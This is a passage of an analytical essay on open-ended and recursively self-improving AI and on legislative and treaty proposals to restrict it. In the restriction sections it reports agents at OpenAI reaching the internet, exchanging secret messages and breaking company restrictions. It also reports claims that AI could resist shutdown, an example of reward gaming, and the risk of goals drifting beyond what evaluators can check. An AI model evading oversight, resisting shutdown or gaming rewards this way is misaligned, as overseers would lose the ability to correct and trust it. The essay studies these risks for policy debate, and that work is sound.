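Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to existing systems to show that AI can have either open-endedness or generality without the other. Their first case is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, whose artifacts are the successive versions of its playing strategy. These are novel to professional players, who would rarely choose the same moves, and learnable, because people who study the program's play improve their results against it. Further training produces versions that beat even those people. However, playing Go against itself can't help a program discover new science. Hughes and colleagues add that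 the search was manageable because the rules of Go constrain it, and that people understand the results largely because people invented the game.

AdA (Adaptive Agent) operates in a much wider domain. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team built it and described it in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world of simple colored objects. Each task combines a landscape, a goal and a set of rules. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with other objects when they come near each other. Some rules are hidden, so the agent must experiment to learn which combinations are useful and which make the goal unreachable.

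The agent gets several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task, and its memory carries over between attempts. The team used meta-learning, Clune's second pillar, to train the agent to adapt to new tasks through this memory alone.

The team generated 50,000 landscapes and 500,000 games, each game consisting of a goal and rules. Pairing landscapes with games gives the 25 billion task variants that Hughes and colleagues mention, though XLand 2.0 can express over 10⁴⁰ tasks. Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so an automatic curriculum trains it on an archive of tasks where, after earlier attempts, it still makes the largest errors in predicting its own rewards. The selected tasks grew more complex as the agent improved, although nobody had programmed the curriculum to favor complexity.

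On 1,000 unfamiliar tasks of the same kind, extra attempts improved AdA's score in more than 80 percent of cases. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players. It failed a few tasks that people could solve, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

Hughes and colleagues consider AdA open-ended for a person who tries to predict what the agent will be able to do next, but only for about a month. They say novelty then starts to level off because the tasks are not rich enough and the network is not large enough. The month is a rough estimate. The Adaptive Agents Team spent a week training a smaller network, then four weeks training the main single-agent version, which at first imitated the smaller one. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that the main version was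 still improving at the end. In experiments with networks of different sizes, progress had slowed for all of them. The leveling off is therefore an inference from the agent's scores, not a measurement of how well people could predict its abilities. The evidence for the proposed causes is better, because larger networks and a larger collection of tasks both raised the scores. POET's novelty also levels off because its range of landscapes is limited.

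A foundation model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer able to model that dataset would eventually have nothing left to learn from the system, as with the television static. No human could model such a dataset, and Hughes and colleagues accept that the system may seem open-ended to people when the subject is broad enough.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the paper judges AlphaGo and AdA from the viewpoint of human observers, but foundation models from the viewpoint of an observer that can take in an entire training set. AlphaGo would also fail to count as open-ended if its observer were the paper's oracle with perfect knowledge of Go. The paper concedes two exceptions. Developers retrain foundation models on new data, including records of how people use them. A model's answers also depend on the text it receives, so a program that kept feeding it the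 results of outside checks could, in principle, lead it to recombine ideas without end. The conclusion that foundation models are not open-ended therefore applies to a model trained once and used by itself, but not necessarily to an agent built on it.

### Whether a superhuman AI would be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. People and societies accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A superhuman AI can, by definition, outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, so they conclude that it must be capable of open-ended invention too.

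The argument depends on how wide a range of tasks a superhuman AI must cover. An AI that was better than any human at medicine, law and programming, but never discovered anything, would arguably fit the definition. Many people would object that such a system is missing something central, and Hughes and colleagues clearly mean to include discovery. But if the range includes discovery, the conclusion follows almost by definition, so it is very likely true but gives little guidance on how to build such an AI.

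The definition also does not specify who the observer is. If an AI's inventions became too advanced for people to follow, they would stop being learnable, and the AI would no longer be open-ended for people. Hughes and colleagues accept this and treat ensuring that people can still understand such a system as one of the main safety problems. A superhuman AI, then, need not be open-ended for humans. It could still be open-ended for another AI or for itself, since the definition allows a system to be its own observer.

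The claim is also about what the AI can do, which may differ from what people let it do. An AI that can make endless discoveries could spend all its time answering routine questions. These objections still allow the conclusion that a superhuman AI could keep producing things that are new and learnable to some sufficiently capable observer. This is plausible and compatible with almost any training method.

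### Whether its training must be open-ended

The claim about training matters more to researchers deciding what to work on, and Hughes and colleagues make it more cautiously than their title suggests. They expected that scaling up models trained on passively collected data would soon bring little improvement and would not be enough for superhuman AI. They do not rule out a sufficient dataset, since any superhuman AI that is built will have learned from some body of data, but they think it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect that data beforehand.

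Hughes and colleagues argue that invention is a skill that comes from experience. To keep making things that are new and understandable, an inventor has to respond to what exists and what the audience knows. A dataset that taught this skill would have to show how ideas develop, but people seldom record that process neatly or completely. Scientists get around this problem by using the scientific method to generate their own data. They propose a hypothesis, test it and add the result to what they know. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the "fastest path" to superhuman AI will be similar, with a foundation model and an open-ended algorithm building up the dataset as they go.

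This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that open-ended training is essential. The internet contains lab notebooks, software histories and long technical discussions, which record at least part of how people arrive at ideas. A model might also learn to do research from many separate problems that people chose, without any single process that keeps producing novelty forever.

In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel (also an author of the 2024 paper) and Grefenstette (2022) make a stronger version of the training claim. They argue that increasingly general intelligence arises "if and only if" open-ended exploration supports it. Their central example is a virtual assistant that shops, books taxis and answers questions online. If it learned from a fixed set of conversations, it would soon fall behind the news and the shops' current products. Retraining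 it on its own experience could make matters worse. An assistant that finds good deals on Amazon visits the site more often, collects more data about its pages and gets better at using them, until it never looks anywhere else. Jiang and colleagues want a separate process that looks for data on which the model still does badly but could improve.

The "if and only if" depends heavily on their definitions. For a given set of tasks, they call one model more general than another if it meets an acceptable standard on more of the tasks and does at least as well on every task where the other already meets that standard. They then use "general intelligence" to mean a system that keeps becoming more general. Such a system needs an endless supply of things to learn. But an AI could become better than people at a wide range of tasks and then stop improving, and their argument doesn't show that this AI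 would need open-ended exploration.

### Four paths to open-ended foundation models

Hughes and colleagues sketch four overlapping ways to make foundation models open-ended, and say that others may exist. One is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. It is difficult to direct the agent's exploration toward things that are both new and learnable, so they suggest putting a "proxy observer" inside the system, such as a language model that estimates what people would find interesting and steers the agent toward it. Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, is an early example of combining a language model with this kind of improvement. It uses a language model to propose tasks and write programs that carry them out, and it saves the programs that work to reuse in harder tasks, all without changing the language model's weights.

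One proposed path to open-ended AI is self-improvement, in which a model produces hypotheses or solutions, evaluates them and learns from the results. It might use search engines, calculators or simulations to check its work. In existing examples, language models criticize and revise their own answers, debug their own code or score their own outputs as a source of reward. To keep improving, the model needs a way of evaluating itself that still works as its abilities grow.

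Task generation extends the approach of POET and AdA, and foundation models make far richer tasks possible. An agent could practice on the internet or in a world model, a network that learns to simulate a scene by predicting what would happen next. DeepMind's Genie is an early world model.

The remaining path uses evolutionary algorithms. Random changes to a program usually break it, but a language model can suggest sensible changes and help judge which versions to keep. DeepMind's FunSearch evolved programs that produced new results in pure mathematics. Eureka evolved code for the reward functions used to train simulated robots.

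Most of these examples involve results that a computer can easily check, though the paper does not emphasize this. A computer can test whether a mathematical construction meets the requirements, whether a program runs, or whether a Minecraft character has obtained a diamond. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that extending the evolution of code beyond specific domains is an unsolved problem. The examples support their view that foundation models make open-ended search more practical, but they don't show that a system could keep judging its discoveries well in subjects without such checks.

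### Whether it must choose its own goals

Researchers who study autotelic agents, which set their own goals, make the strongest case for letting AI systems choose what to pursue. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys this work, which borrows from the psychology of child development. Children invent problems for themselves and can tell when they have solved them. These researchers argue that only agents able to do the same could explore an open-ended world and build an open-ended repertoire of skills.

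Colas and colleagues separate goal-setting from ordinary curiosity. A curious agent might get a reward for meeting something it failed to predict, without aiming at anything in particular. An autotelic agent gets its reward for achieving a goal it set. They define a goal as a pair:

g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress toward it. If a simulated walker's goal were to hop backward, z might be a code for that goal and R might measure how far the walker had traveled backward on one leg. In standard training, engineers supply both z and R, but an autotelic agent has to generate its own goals and judge its own progress.

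Hughes and colleagues do not argue that agents must set their own goals. They describe agents that do so as an extension of reinforcement learning, which makes them one option within one of the four paths. Their examples show that a system can meet their definition without choosing its own goals. AlphaGo always tries to win at Go. AdA is given each goal, which is to bring about or avoid a specified relation between two objects, and it earns a reward only when it satisfies that goal.

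Jiang and colleagues do not require the system to choose its own goals either. In their framework, the designer or the system could decide what data to collect next, and human experts could guide the search. Engineers could therefore run an open-ended training process in which people approved every new batch of tasks, although this might be slow.

Whether a system chooses its own goals depends on what counts as the agent. Colas and colleagues note that engineers can often make a system autotelic by moving the part that generates goals inside the agent. AdA's network is given its goals, but an automatic curriculum chooses which tasks it practices, and each task includes a goal. If the curriculum counts as part of the system, then the system does choose among goals, but only from a collection that its designers generated in advance, and it never invents a kind of goal that XLand cannot express.

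Goals may matter more as systems become more general, because people can list the possible goals in a world of colored objects but not every useful research question. An AI that ran an entire research program would at least have to set intermediate goals, such as finding out why an experiment failed. But it could do this in pursuit of an aim that people had given it, so this doesn't establish that a superhuman AI must choose its ultimate aims.

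### Recursive and the "fastest path"

In May 2026, several leading researchers in the field launched Recursive, a company based on these ideas. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that investors valued it at $4.65 billion. Richard Socher, formerly of the software company Salesforce, and Rocktäschel lead the company, and Clune is also a co-founder. Recursive's launch announcement called open-ended, recursively self-improving AI the "fastest path to superintelligence". In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems continue the process.

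On its website, Recursive closely follows Clune's reasoning, citing the same evidence from evolution and the same trend away from hand-designed methods. It adds that AI research is itself an open-ended process and concludes that AI should take over that research. In the interview *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, Socher says the company aims to automate the whole process of thinking of research ideas, implementing them and validating them. The company plans to start with AI research and later expand to other sciences.

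Its published results are more limited than this program. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements and tests it, validates the result, and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. The system achieved the best results so far on three benchmarks: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small model quickly, and speeding up code that runs on AI chips. According to Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), one of these results beat a record that people had spent two years improving. In all three cases, people set the system's objective. The results are good evidence that AI can automate research that has a clear score, but they don't yet show a system that keeps finding worthwhile questions by itself.

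Recursive is betting heavily that more computing power will help. Its agreement with Amazon commits about two-thirds of the money it raised, and the company says this is the smallest such deal it will sign (Dina, 2026, *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*).

Recursive's "fastest path" claim combines self-improvement and open-endedness, which can exist separately. A system could recursively improve itself toward one fixed score, such as training speed, without being open-ended. POET generates new problems without changing its own training algorithm. Recursive is betting that the combination will work best, because a self-improving system with a fixed objective might run out of useful improvements, while an open-ended one could keep finding new kinds of improvement.

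Calling open-ended training the "fastest" route to superhuman AI is also a weaker claim than calling it "essential". A single success by another method would disprove the claim that it is essential, but the claim that it is fastest allows for other methods to succeed later. Testing the weaker claim would require comparing Recursive's progress with that of its competitors, which is difficult because they use some of the same methods. The Next Web (2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use AI in their own research, although none has built its whole business around recursive self-improvement.

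The two claims also have different implications for restricting this research. If open-ended training is essential, a complete and effective ban on it would prevent superhuman AI for as long as the ban lasted. If it is the fastest method but not the only one, the ban would delay superhuman AI by an amount that depends on how good the alternatives are.

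## The case for restricting AI systems that direct their own learning

Whether a ban would prevent superhuman AI or only delay it matters most to people who think such AI would be dangerous. They want to restrict open-ended AI because the system takes over decisions about its own learning, the same feature that attracts its supporters. They worry that its abilities will grow faster than people can assess them, that it will change after passing its safety tests, and that any goals it sets for itself will drift away from what people intended.

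### Improvement that outpaces assessment

Suppose evaluators need four weeks to test an AI system, and its ability on some scale doubles every eight weeks. By the time they have their results, the system will be about 1.4 times as capable as the one they began testing. In general:

growth during the test = 2^(e/d)

Here e is the length of the test and d is the doubling time. If the doubling time falls to one week and the test still takes four weeks, the system becomes 16 times as capable during the test. General ability has no agreed unit, so these numbers are only illustrative.

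Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to expect the doubling time to fall, because each improved version may be faster at producing the next. Suppose the first improvement takes eight weeks and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The evaluators would barely have time to test the first new version before the second arrived, and they would be behind from then on. In theory, the system could make unlimited improvements within 16 weeks. No real system could do this, because experiments take time and chips are limited, but one that followed the pattern for only a few steps would still produce new versions faster than the evaluators could test them.

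The opposite assumption, that each improvement is harder to find than the last, is also reasonable. In that case, the doubling time rises and evaluators can catch up. The open-ended systems built so far fit this pattern better, since POET, Enhanced POET and AdA all slowed. However, these systems worked in narrow worlds and could not change their own learning algorithms, so they are weak evidence about a system that can.

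There is better evidence that companies can miss what their systems are doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. According to the office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The account comes from a politician arguing for a ban, and it doesn't say that the agents retrained or improved themselves. It supports the narrower point that agents can do a lot before anyone notices, which would matter more if they were also becoming more capable.

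### Safety tests that go out of date

Developers can finish training an ordinary model, freeze its weights and give that version to testers, but a system that never stops learning has no finished version. Someone who inspected POET's kneeling walker, for example, would have missed the standing one that later replaced it on the same course.

Freezing the weights solves only part of the problem, because AdA and Voyager both get better at tasks without any change to their weights. A test of Voyager on its first day would not show what it could do on its hundredth with the Minecraft programs it had saved by then.

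Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness makes this argument more precise, although they did not write it for this purpose. Suppose the observer is a safety evaluator, and the loss function measures how badly the evaluator predicts harmful behavior. The novelty condition then means that, however long the evaluator has studied the system, some later version will be harder to predict than any given earlier one. An approval based on a single inspection therefore can't stay equally reliable forever. But the learnability condition means that the evaluator's predictions improve with each new version they see, which supports repeated inspection rather than a complete ban.

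This reasoning applies only to systems whose harmful behavior keeps taking new forms. A generator of obstacle courses may endlessly produce landscapes that surprise an evaluator, even though the harm it can do is entirely predictable.

Repeated inspection also has to be practical. If a system produces ten versions a day and each test takes four weeks, 280 new versions appear during a single test. The operator could pause the system after each version, but it would lose most of its speed. Alternatively, the operator could approve a range of changes in advance, but this works only if the range is predictable.

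### Goals that drift

When engineers write the function that measures progress toward a goal, they can compare the agent's behavior with what they meant and correct any mistake. An agent that writes its own function also judges its own success, so it may never notice an error. Suppose a simulated walker sets itself the goal of hopping backward but writes a function that measures only backward distance. It could fall backward, get a good score and record that it had learned to hop.

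Small errors could also add up. Imagine that the agent bases each new goal on the previous one and makes a small random error each time. The goal then moves away from the original intention like the dot in a random walk. After n changes, its typical distance from where it began is:

typical distance = √n × σ

Here σ is the typical size of one error. After 100 changes, the goal has drifted ten times as far as after one, and after 10,000, a hundred times as far. A supervisor who compares each goal only with the previous one might approve every change, because none looks alarming. Comparing each goal with the original would reveal the drift.

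Real drift may not be random. It could be faster if the system favors goals on which it easily scores well, or slower if the designers regularly correct it. The designers could also fix the system's ultimate aim and let it choose only intermediate goals. This works well when the aim is precise, but much less well when it is vague, because almost any goal could be said to serve a vague aim.

People who support restrictions worry most about a system whose goals have drifted and which no longer accepts correction. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* (the law firm Pinsent Masons, 2026) quotes the British MP Alex Sobel, who told the House of Commons that superintelligent AI could improve itself, replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. He also said that nobody knows how to keep such a system under human control. If he is right, finding the drift after training would be too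 late, so the limits would have to apply during development.

### A premise that both sides can share

People who believe that open-ended training is essential to superhuman AI have a good reason to fund open-endedness research if they want such AI, and an equally good reason to ban it if they don't. The two groups disagree about whether anyone should build superhuman AI, or whether anyone could make it safe.

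The shared premise has to be about training, because a regulator can't work out which experiments to stop from the claim that a finished superhuman AI would be open-ended.

Even if the training claim is true, a ban need not cover the whole field. A method can be necessary for superhuman AI but far from sufficient, as POET's walkers show. A regulator could restrict only the systems that could plausibly lead to superhuman AI and leave small or narrow ones alone, provided it could tell them apart.

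The more convincingly open-endedness researchers argue that their methods are essential to superhuman AI, the more reason people who fear such AI have to restrict those methods. Opponents who are unsure whether open-ended training is essential or only the fastest route would do better with a rule that applies however a system was trained. Some of the main restriction proposals contain such a rule, while others prohibit self-improvement directly.

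### Proposals that ban self-improvement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the shortest and broadest wording of this restriction. In March 2024 the scientists issued a consensus statement in Beijing that set out "red lines" for AI. Its signatories included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", which also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The others concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving the system's designers or regulators.

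This wording restricts what a system is able to do, so on a strict reading a system could cross the line before it had improved itself. It also requires people to both approve and assist. An operator who authorizes a range of changes and leaves the system running overnight has given approval, but it is doubtful that this counts as assistance. The statement doesn't define improvement or specify who may approve it. A consensus statement can leave these points open, but a law based on it would have to settle them.

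*A Narrow Path* (2024) is a much longer plan, which aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. In its first phase, countries would adopt laws and create institutions that stop the development of AI that people can't control. The second phase would add international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining the ban, and the third would develop the science needed to build powerful AI under human control. One of the plan's safety conditions, "No AIs improving other AIs", applies to what it calls found systems, meaning AI systems found through mathematical optimization. A trained neural network is a found system because optimization set its weights, whereas a program that people wrote line by line is not.

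California congressman Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act comes closest to turning these ideas into US law. At the end of September 2026, Khanna was still planning to introduce the bill and had shared a summary with the broadcaster CNBC. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. These provisions closely match the worries about rapid improvement and drifting goals.

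The ban on self-improving models would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. The agency would license training and deployment, so it could act before a dangerous system existed. Independent auditors would work inside every leading AI company and report directly to the agency. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

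The bill's reach depends largely on how it defines recursive self-improvement. A narrow definition might cover only a system that rewrites its own learning algorithm and then repeats the process unaided, while a broad one might cover any use of one model to help train its successor. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, a list that leaves out Recursive, the company most openly committed to self-improving AI. The ban might still apply to Recursive, since its scope is separate from the agency's focus.

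California is also considering limits of this kind. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package, introduced on December 7, 2026, that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

### Proposals that limit computing power

To enforce a ban on self-improvement, regulators must know what happens inside a training process. A limit on computing power is easier to check, because regulators can calculate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. The limit applies equally to open-ended training and training on a fixed dataset.

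In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues against building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He favors AI tools that lack at least one of these, such as a system that predicts protein structures very well but does nothing else. He proposes caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. The second cap equals the output of 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. It would limit how much work a self-improving AI could do after its initial training, including work on its own successor.

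A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would also prohibit using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Runs above 10²² operations but below these limits would be allowed under monitoring. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement.

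One weakness of computing limits, raised by a reader in the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, is that monitoring large data centers does little to stop progress in algorithms. If a better learning algorithm needs only a tenth of the computation, a developer can get the result of a 10²⁵-operation run with 10²⁴ operations and stay within the limit. The MIRI treaty addresses this by restricting research as well as training, including research into more efficient AI algorithms. This closes the loophole but is much more intrusive, because regulators have to decide which ideas people may work on.

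### Proposals that ban superintelligence itself

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw developing or deploying superintelligent AI, whatever method produced it. Accounts of the bill's status on September 23, 2026, the day of its release, differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says they introduced it, while Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says they unveiled it and that it did not yet have a number.

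Three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar had published a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), that defined superintelligence as AI with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. This included AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A second part of the definition covered systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

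The released bill appears to be narrower than the summary. Stan describes its first test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks, and the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also uses "exceeds". Under the summary's wording, an AI that only equaled people across a broad range of tasks would be illegal, including the general AI that Clune hopes to produce. Under the later wording, such an AI would meet the first test only once it surpassed people.

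Developers can't be certain before training whether a system will surpass people, so a ban on systems that do needs some earlier warning. The bill therefore adds a temporary pause on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The ten million chips in the earlier example about evolution could do that much computation in about 17 minutes. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call.

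The bill also addresses AI systems that can modify their own functions, but accounts of how it treats them conflict. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including this ability. Stan reports that an official summary of the bill lists the ability as a warning sign. A ban on every such system could make some self-directed learning illegal regardless of how capable the system is, whereas a warning sign might only lead to closer monitoring.

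Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

A British bill takes a similar approach but defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Sobel introduced it in Parliament in September 2026. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* says the bill would also monitor and restrict the precursors to superintelligence. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government has declined to back the bill but is exploring narrower measures.

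The proposals differ most in their computing limits and in what would end or relax the restrictions:

| Proposal | Limit on computing power | What would end or relax the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | None for self-improvement; registration above unspecified thresholds | Explicit human approval and assistance in each case; no end date |
| *A Narrow Path* | None in its definition of a found system | Designed to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years |
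| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ operations for training; 10²⁰ per second for running | An international agreement to lift the cap |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ operations for training; 10²³ for further training | A finding that development can continue without catastrophic risk |
| Khanna's bill | None reported | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ operations, for the pause only | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules; the superintelligence ban is permanent |

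Cappelletti reports that a central argument against sweeping US restrictions is that China might continue while the United States slows down. Sanders answers that the two countries could negotiate limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and the bill would make this official policy. The nuclear agreements are reasonable evidence that rivals can cooperate, but they mostly limited weapons that inspectors could count, and a change to a learning algorithm is much easier to hide. Large concentrations of chips are probably easier to inspect, which favors treaties based on computing power.

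### Whether a ban on AIs improving AIs is too broad

Some people who want strong limits on AI still oppose this ban. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one commenter supported a version of the plan with its other three safety conditions but would leave out "No AIs improving other AIs". The commenter argued that this condition would do little about dangers the rest of the plan didn't already address, and that it would be too unpopular for governments to adopt unless they weakened it until it was useless.

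The plan answers that its definition of found systems already deals with much of the problem. The condition applies only to systems produced by optimization, so it doesn't affect ordinary software or any other code that people write. According to the plan, the condition would affect a very small share of AI activity and so be much less of a burden than the objection assumed.

Another commenter pointed out that optimization also produced the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, so the definition covers all of them. The authors did not answer this in the discussion. The commenter is right about the definition, but the condition prohibits AIs from improving other AIs, so people could presumably still use ChatGPT to draft letters or look for errors in a tax return.

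The condition would, however, affect much of AI research. A strict reading could prohibit a language model from suggesting a better training program, writing practice problems for another model or grading its answers. A looser reading might allow all of these as long as a person decided which results to use, but if people simply accepted whatever the AI proposed, the condition would do little to slow improvement. The objection therefore raises a real difficulty. The found-systems definition doesn't solve it, because it only separates AI from ordinary software, and separating dangerous improvement from routine assistance is harder.

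The claim that the condition adds little protection is less convincing. If recursive self-improvement could outpace evaluators, it could become dangerous during development, before a pre-release test could catch it. A rule against it would address that danger. A strict enough limit on computing power might make the rule unnecessary, but only if algorithms did not improve too quickly.

The prediction about unpopularity has proved less accurate. Two years after the exchange, a member of Congress built a bill around a similar ban, and Cappelletti reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the broader Sanders–Casar bill. That bill is still unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits, praised the bill's sponsors but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

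## The view that open-ended research can go ahead if safety work accompanies it

Many open-endedness researchers share the worries behind the restriction proposals but think the research should continue alongside safety work. Clune took this position in 2019, when he proposed AI-GAs and called them more dangerous than the manual path.

### Clune's reasons for publishing

Clune's largest worry was that an AI-GA is, by definition, an attempt to start a runaway process that leads to intelligence greater than ours. He argued that a program that recognizes images, plays Go or generates text would not suddenly become sentient, however much computing power it was given, but that an AI-GA might if a scientist happened to combine the right ingredients with enough computation. The scientist might find out only afterward. Clune thought this was unlikely soon and expected clear signs of progress first,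 but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

He also expected people to have less control over the values of an AI that an algorithm produced. A researcher who copied evolution's ruthless competition might get a violent or deceptive agent, because those traits helped it win. An AI produced by an algorithm would probably be harder to understand than one that people had built piece by piece, although he conceded that ordinary neural networks are already so opaque that the difference might not matter. He also worried that simulated agents might be able to suffer, as countless animals did before evolution produced people.

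Clune published anyway because he believes that technology does more good than harm, though he allowed that AI-GAs could be an exception. He thought society would be better prepared if it knew about the path and its risks. He also found it hard to imagine that people would leave the fastest path to general AI unexplored. These are good reasons to warn people about AI-GAs, but Clune also recommended investing more in them. That recommendation depends on his beliefs that the benefits outweigh the risks and that someone will build the technology regardless.

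He attached a condition to it. Researchers working on AI-GAs should stay in constant contact with safety researchers and preferably do safety research themselves.

### Three levels of objectives

Clune followed his own advice the next year in a paper with Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman. They distinguish three things that can differ in an open-ended search. The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents themselves pursue, if they can learn.

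Ordinary training has gaps between these levels too. Someone who wants clean floors might reward a robot vacuum for the dirt it collects, and the robot might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt repeatedly. But that reward at least resembles the goal, so the designer can compare the two. A designer can tell very little about what will emerge from an open-ended rule like evolution's, that organisms must survive and reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the conditions but doesn't choose the products.

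The agents' own drives can then depart from the explicit incentive when conditions change. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but where food is plentiful it contributes to obesity. Sexual desire encouraged reproduction until people invented birth control. Such departures are a particular problem for open-ended systems like POET, which keep changing the conditions their agents face.

Ecoffet and colleagues even argue that such a gap can be desirable. If evolution's goal had been to produce beneficial intelligence, the gap would have helped, since much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, depends on humans not devoting themselves to having as many descendants as possible. Most safety research tries to keep an AI's incentives close to those its designers specified, whereas open-ended search might work best when its agents outgrow them.

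This argument judges the outcome from the agents' point of view. Humans naturally approve of human values, but the designers of an open-ended AI would be in evolution's position, and they could end up with agents that were glad to have outgrown what people wanted.

The evidence on whether people can control such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of evolution afterward. But the cane toads released in Australia damaged the environment and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues make few confident recommendations and mostly propose research. For example, researchers could test whether novelty search can find many new behaviors without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. They could also test POET's walkers in a simulator with different physics, or develop tools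 that automatically explain network designs no human has seen.

The safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that this required a separate field. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, he wrote that the work would look much like safety work for AI trained by reinforcement learning, and that the differences were "differences in difficulty". If he is right, open-endedness researchers can use many existing methods. But those methods were not reliable even for ordinary systems, so a harder version of the same problem is still a reason for caution.

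### Whether people can keep up

Hughes and colleagues (2024) argue that safety and open-endedness research must proceed together, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system works. They describe how knowledge passes between people and AI: AI builds on its own discoveries, people try to understand them, and people's knowledge and feedback guide what the AI does next. They see a chance to add safeguards at each of these points.

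Hughes and colleagues' most distinctive argument is that an open-ended system has to keep people informed to work, as well as to be safe. Once people can't follow a system, it is no longer open-ended for them, and they can't oversee it properly. Hughes and colleagues call solutions to such problems "minimum specifications" and say researchers shouldn't try to build a system without them. They suggest automated tools that explain a system's behavior, or systems whose goal is to teach their observers.

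This gives even researchers who are interested only in open-endedness a reason to care about safety. But the argument is largely about a definition, and a system that no longer counts as open-ended for people can keep running and remain profitable. A company could sell a chip design that worked well even if none of its engineers understood why, so commercial pressure won't necessarily favor systems that people can understand.

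Safe oversight also requires more than learnability. An engineer might keep getting better at predicting the fuel consumption of new aircraft designs while missing a fault in the wings. Someone who understands a new toxin perfectly may still be unable to stop others from making it.

Hughes and colleagues treat control as a separate problem. Open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective to adjust, and they are unpredictable by design. Even a harmless one might end up producing only obscure theorems or useless proteins. People would need a way to redirect it, and it would have to alert them to important surprises. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to direct such a system effectively toward an objective while keeping it open-ended.

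Some risks extend beyond any single system. New inventions might arrive faster than laws and institutions can adapt, and systems that are safe separately might interact badly. Because some of these failures may be impossible to predict, Hughes and colleagues want safety measures that adapt and grow stronger as problems appear. This approach is sensible for failures people can recover from, but it offers much less protection if the first serious failure is irreversible, as many supporters of restrictions fear.

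### Whether safety must come first

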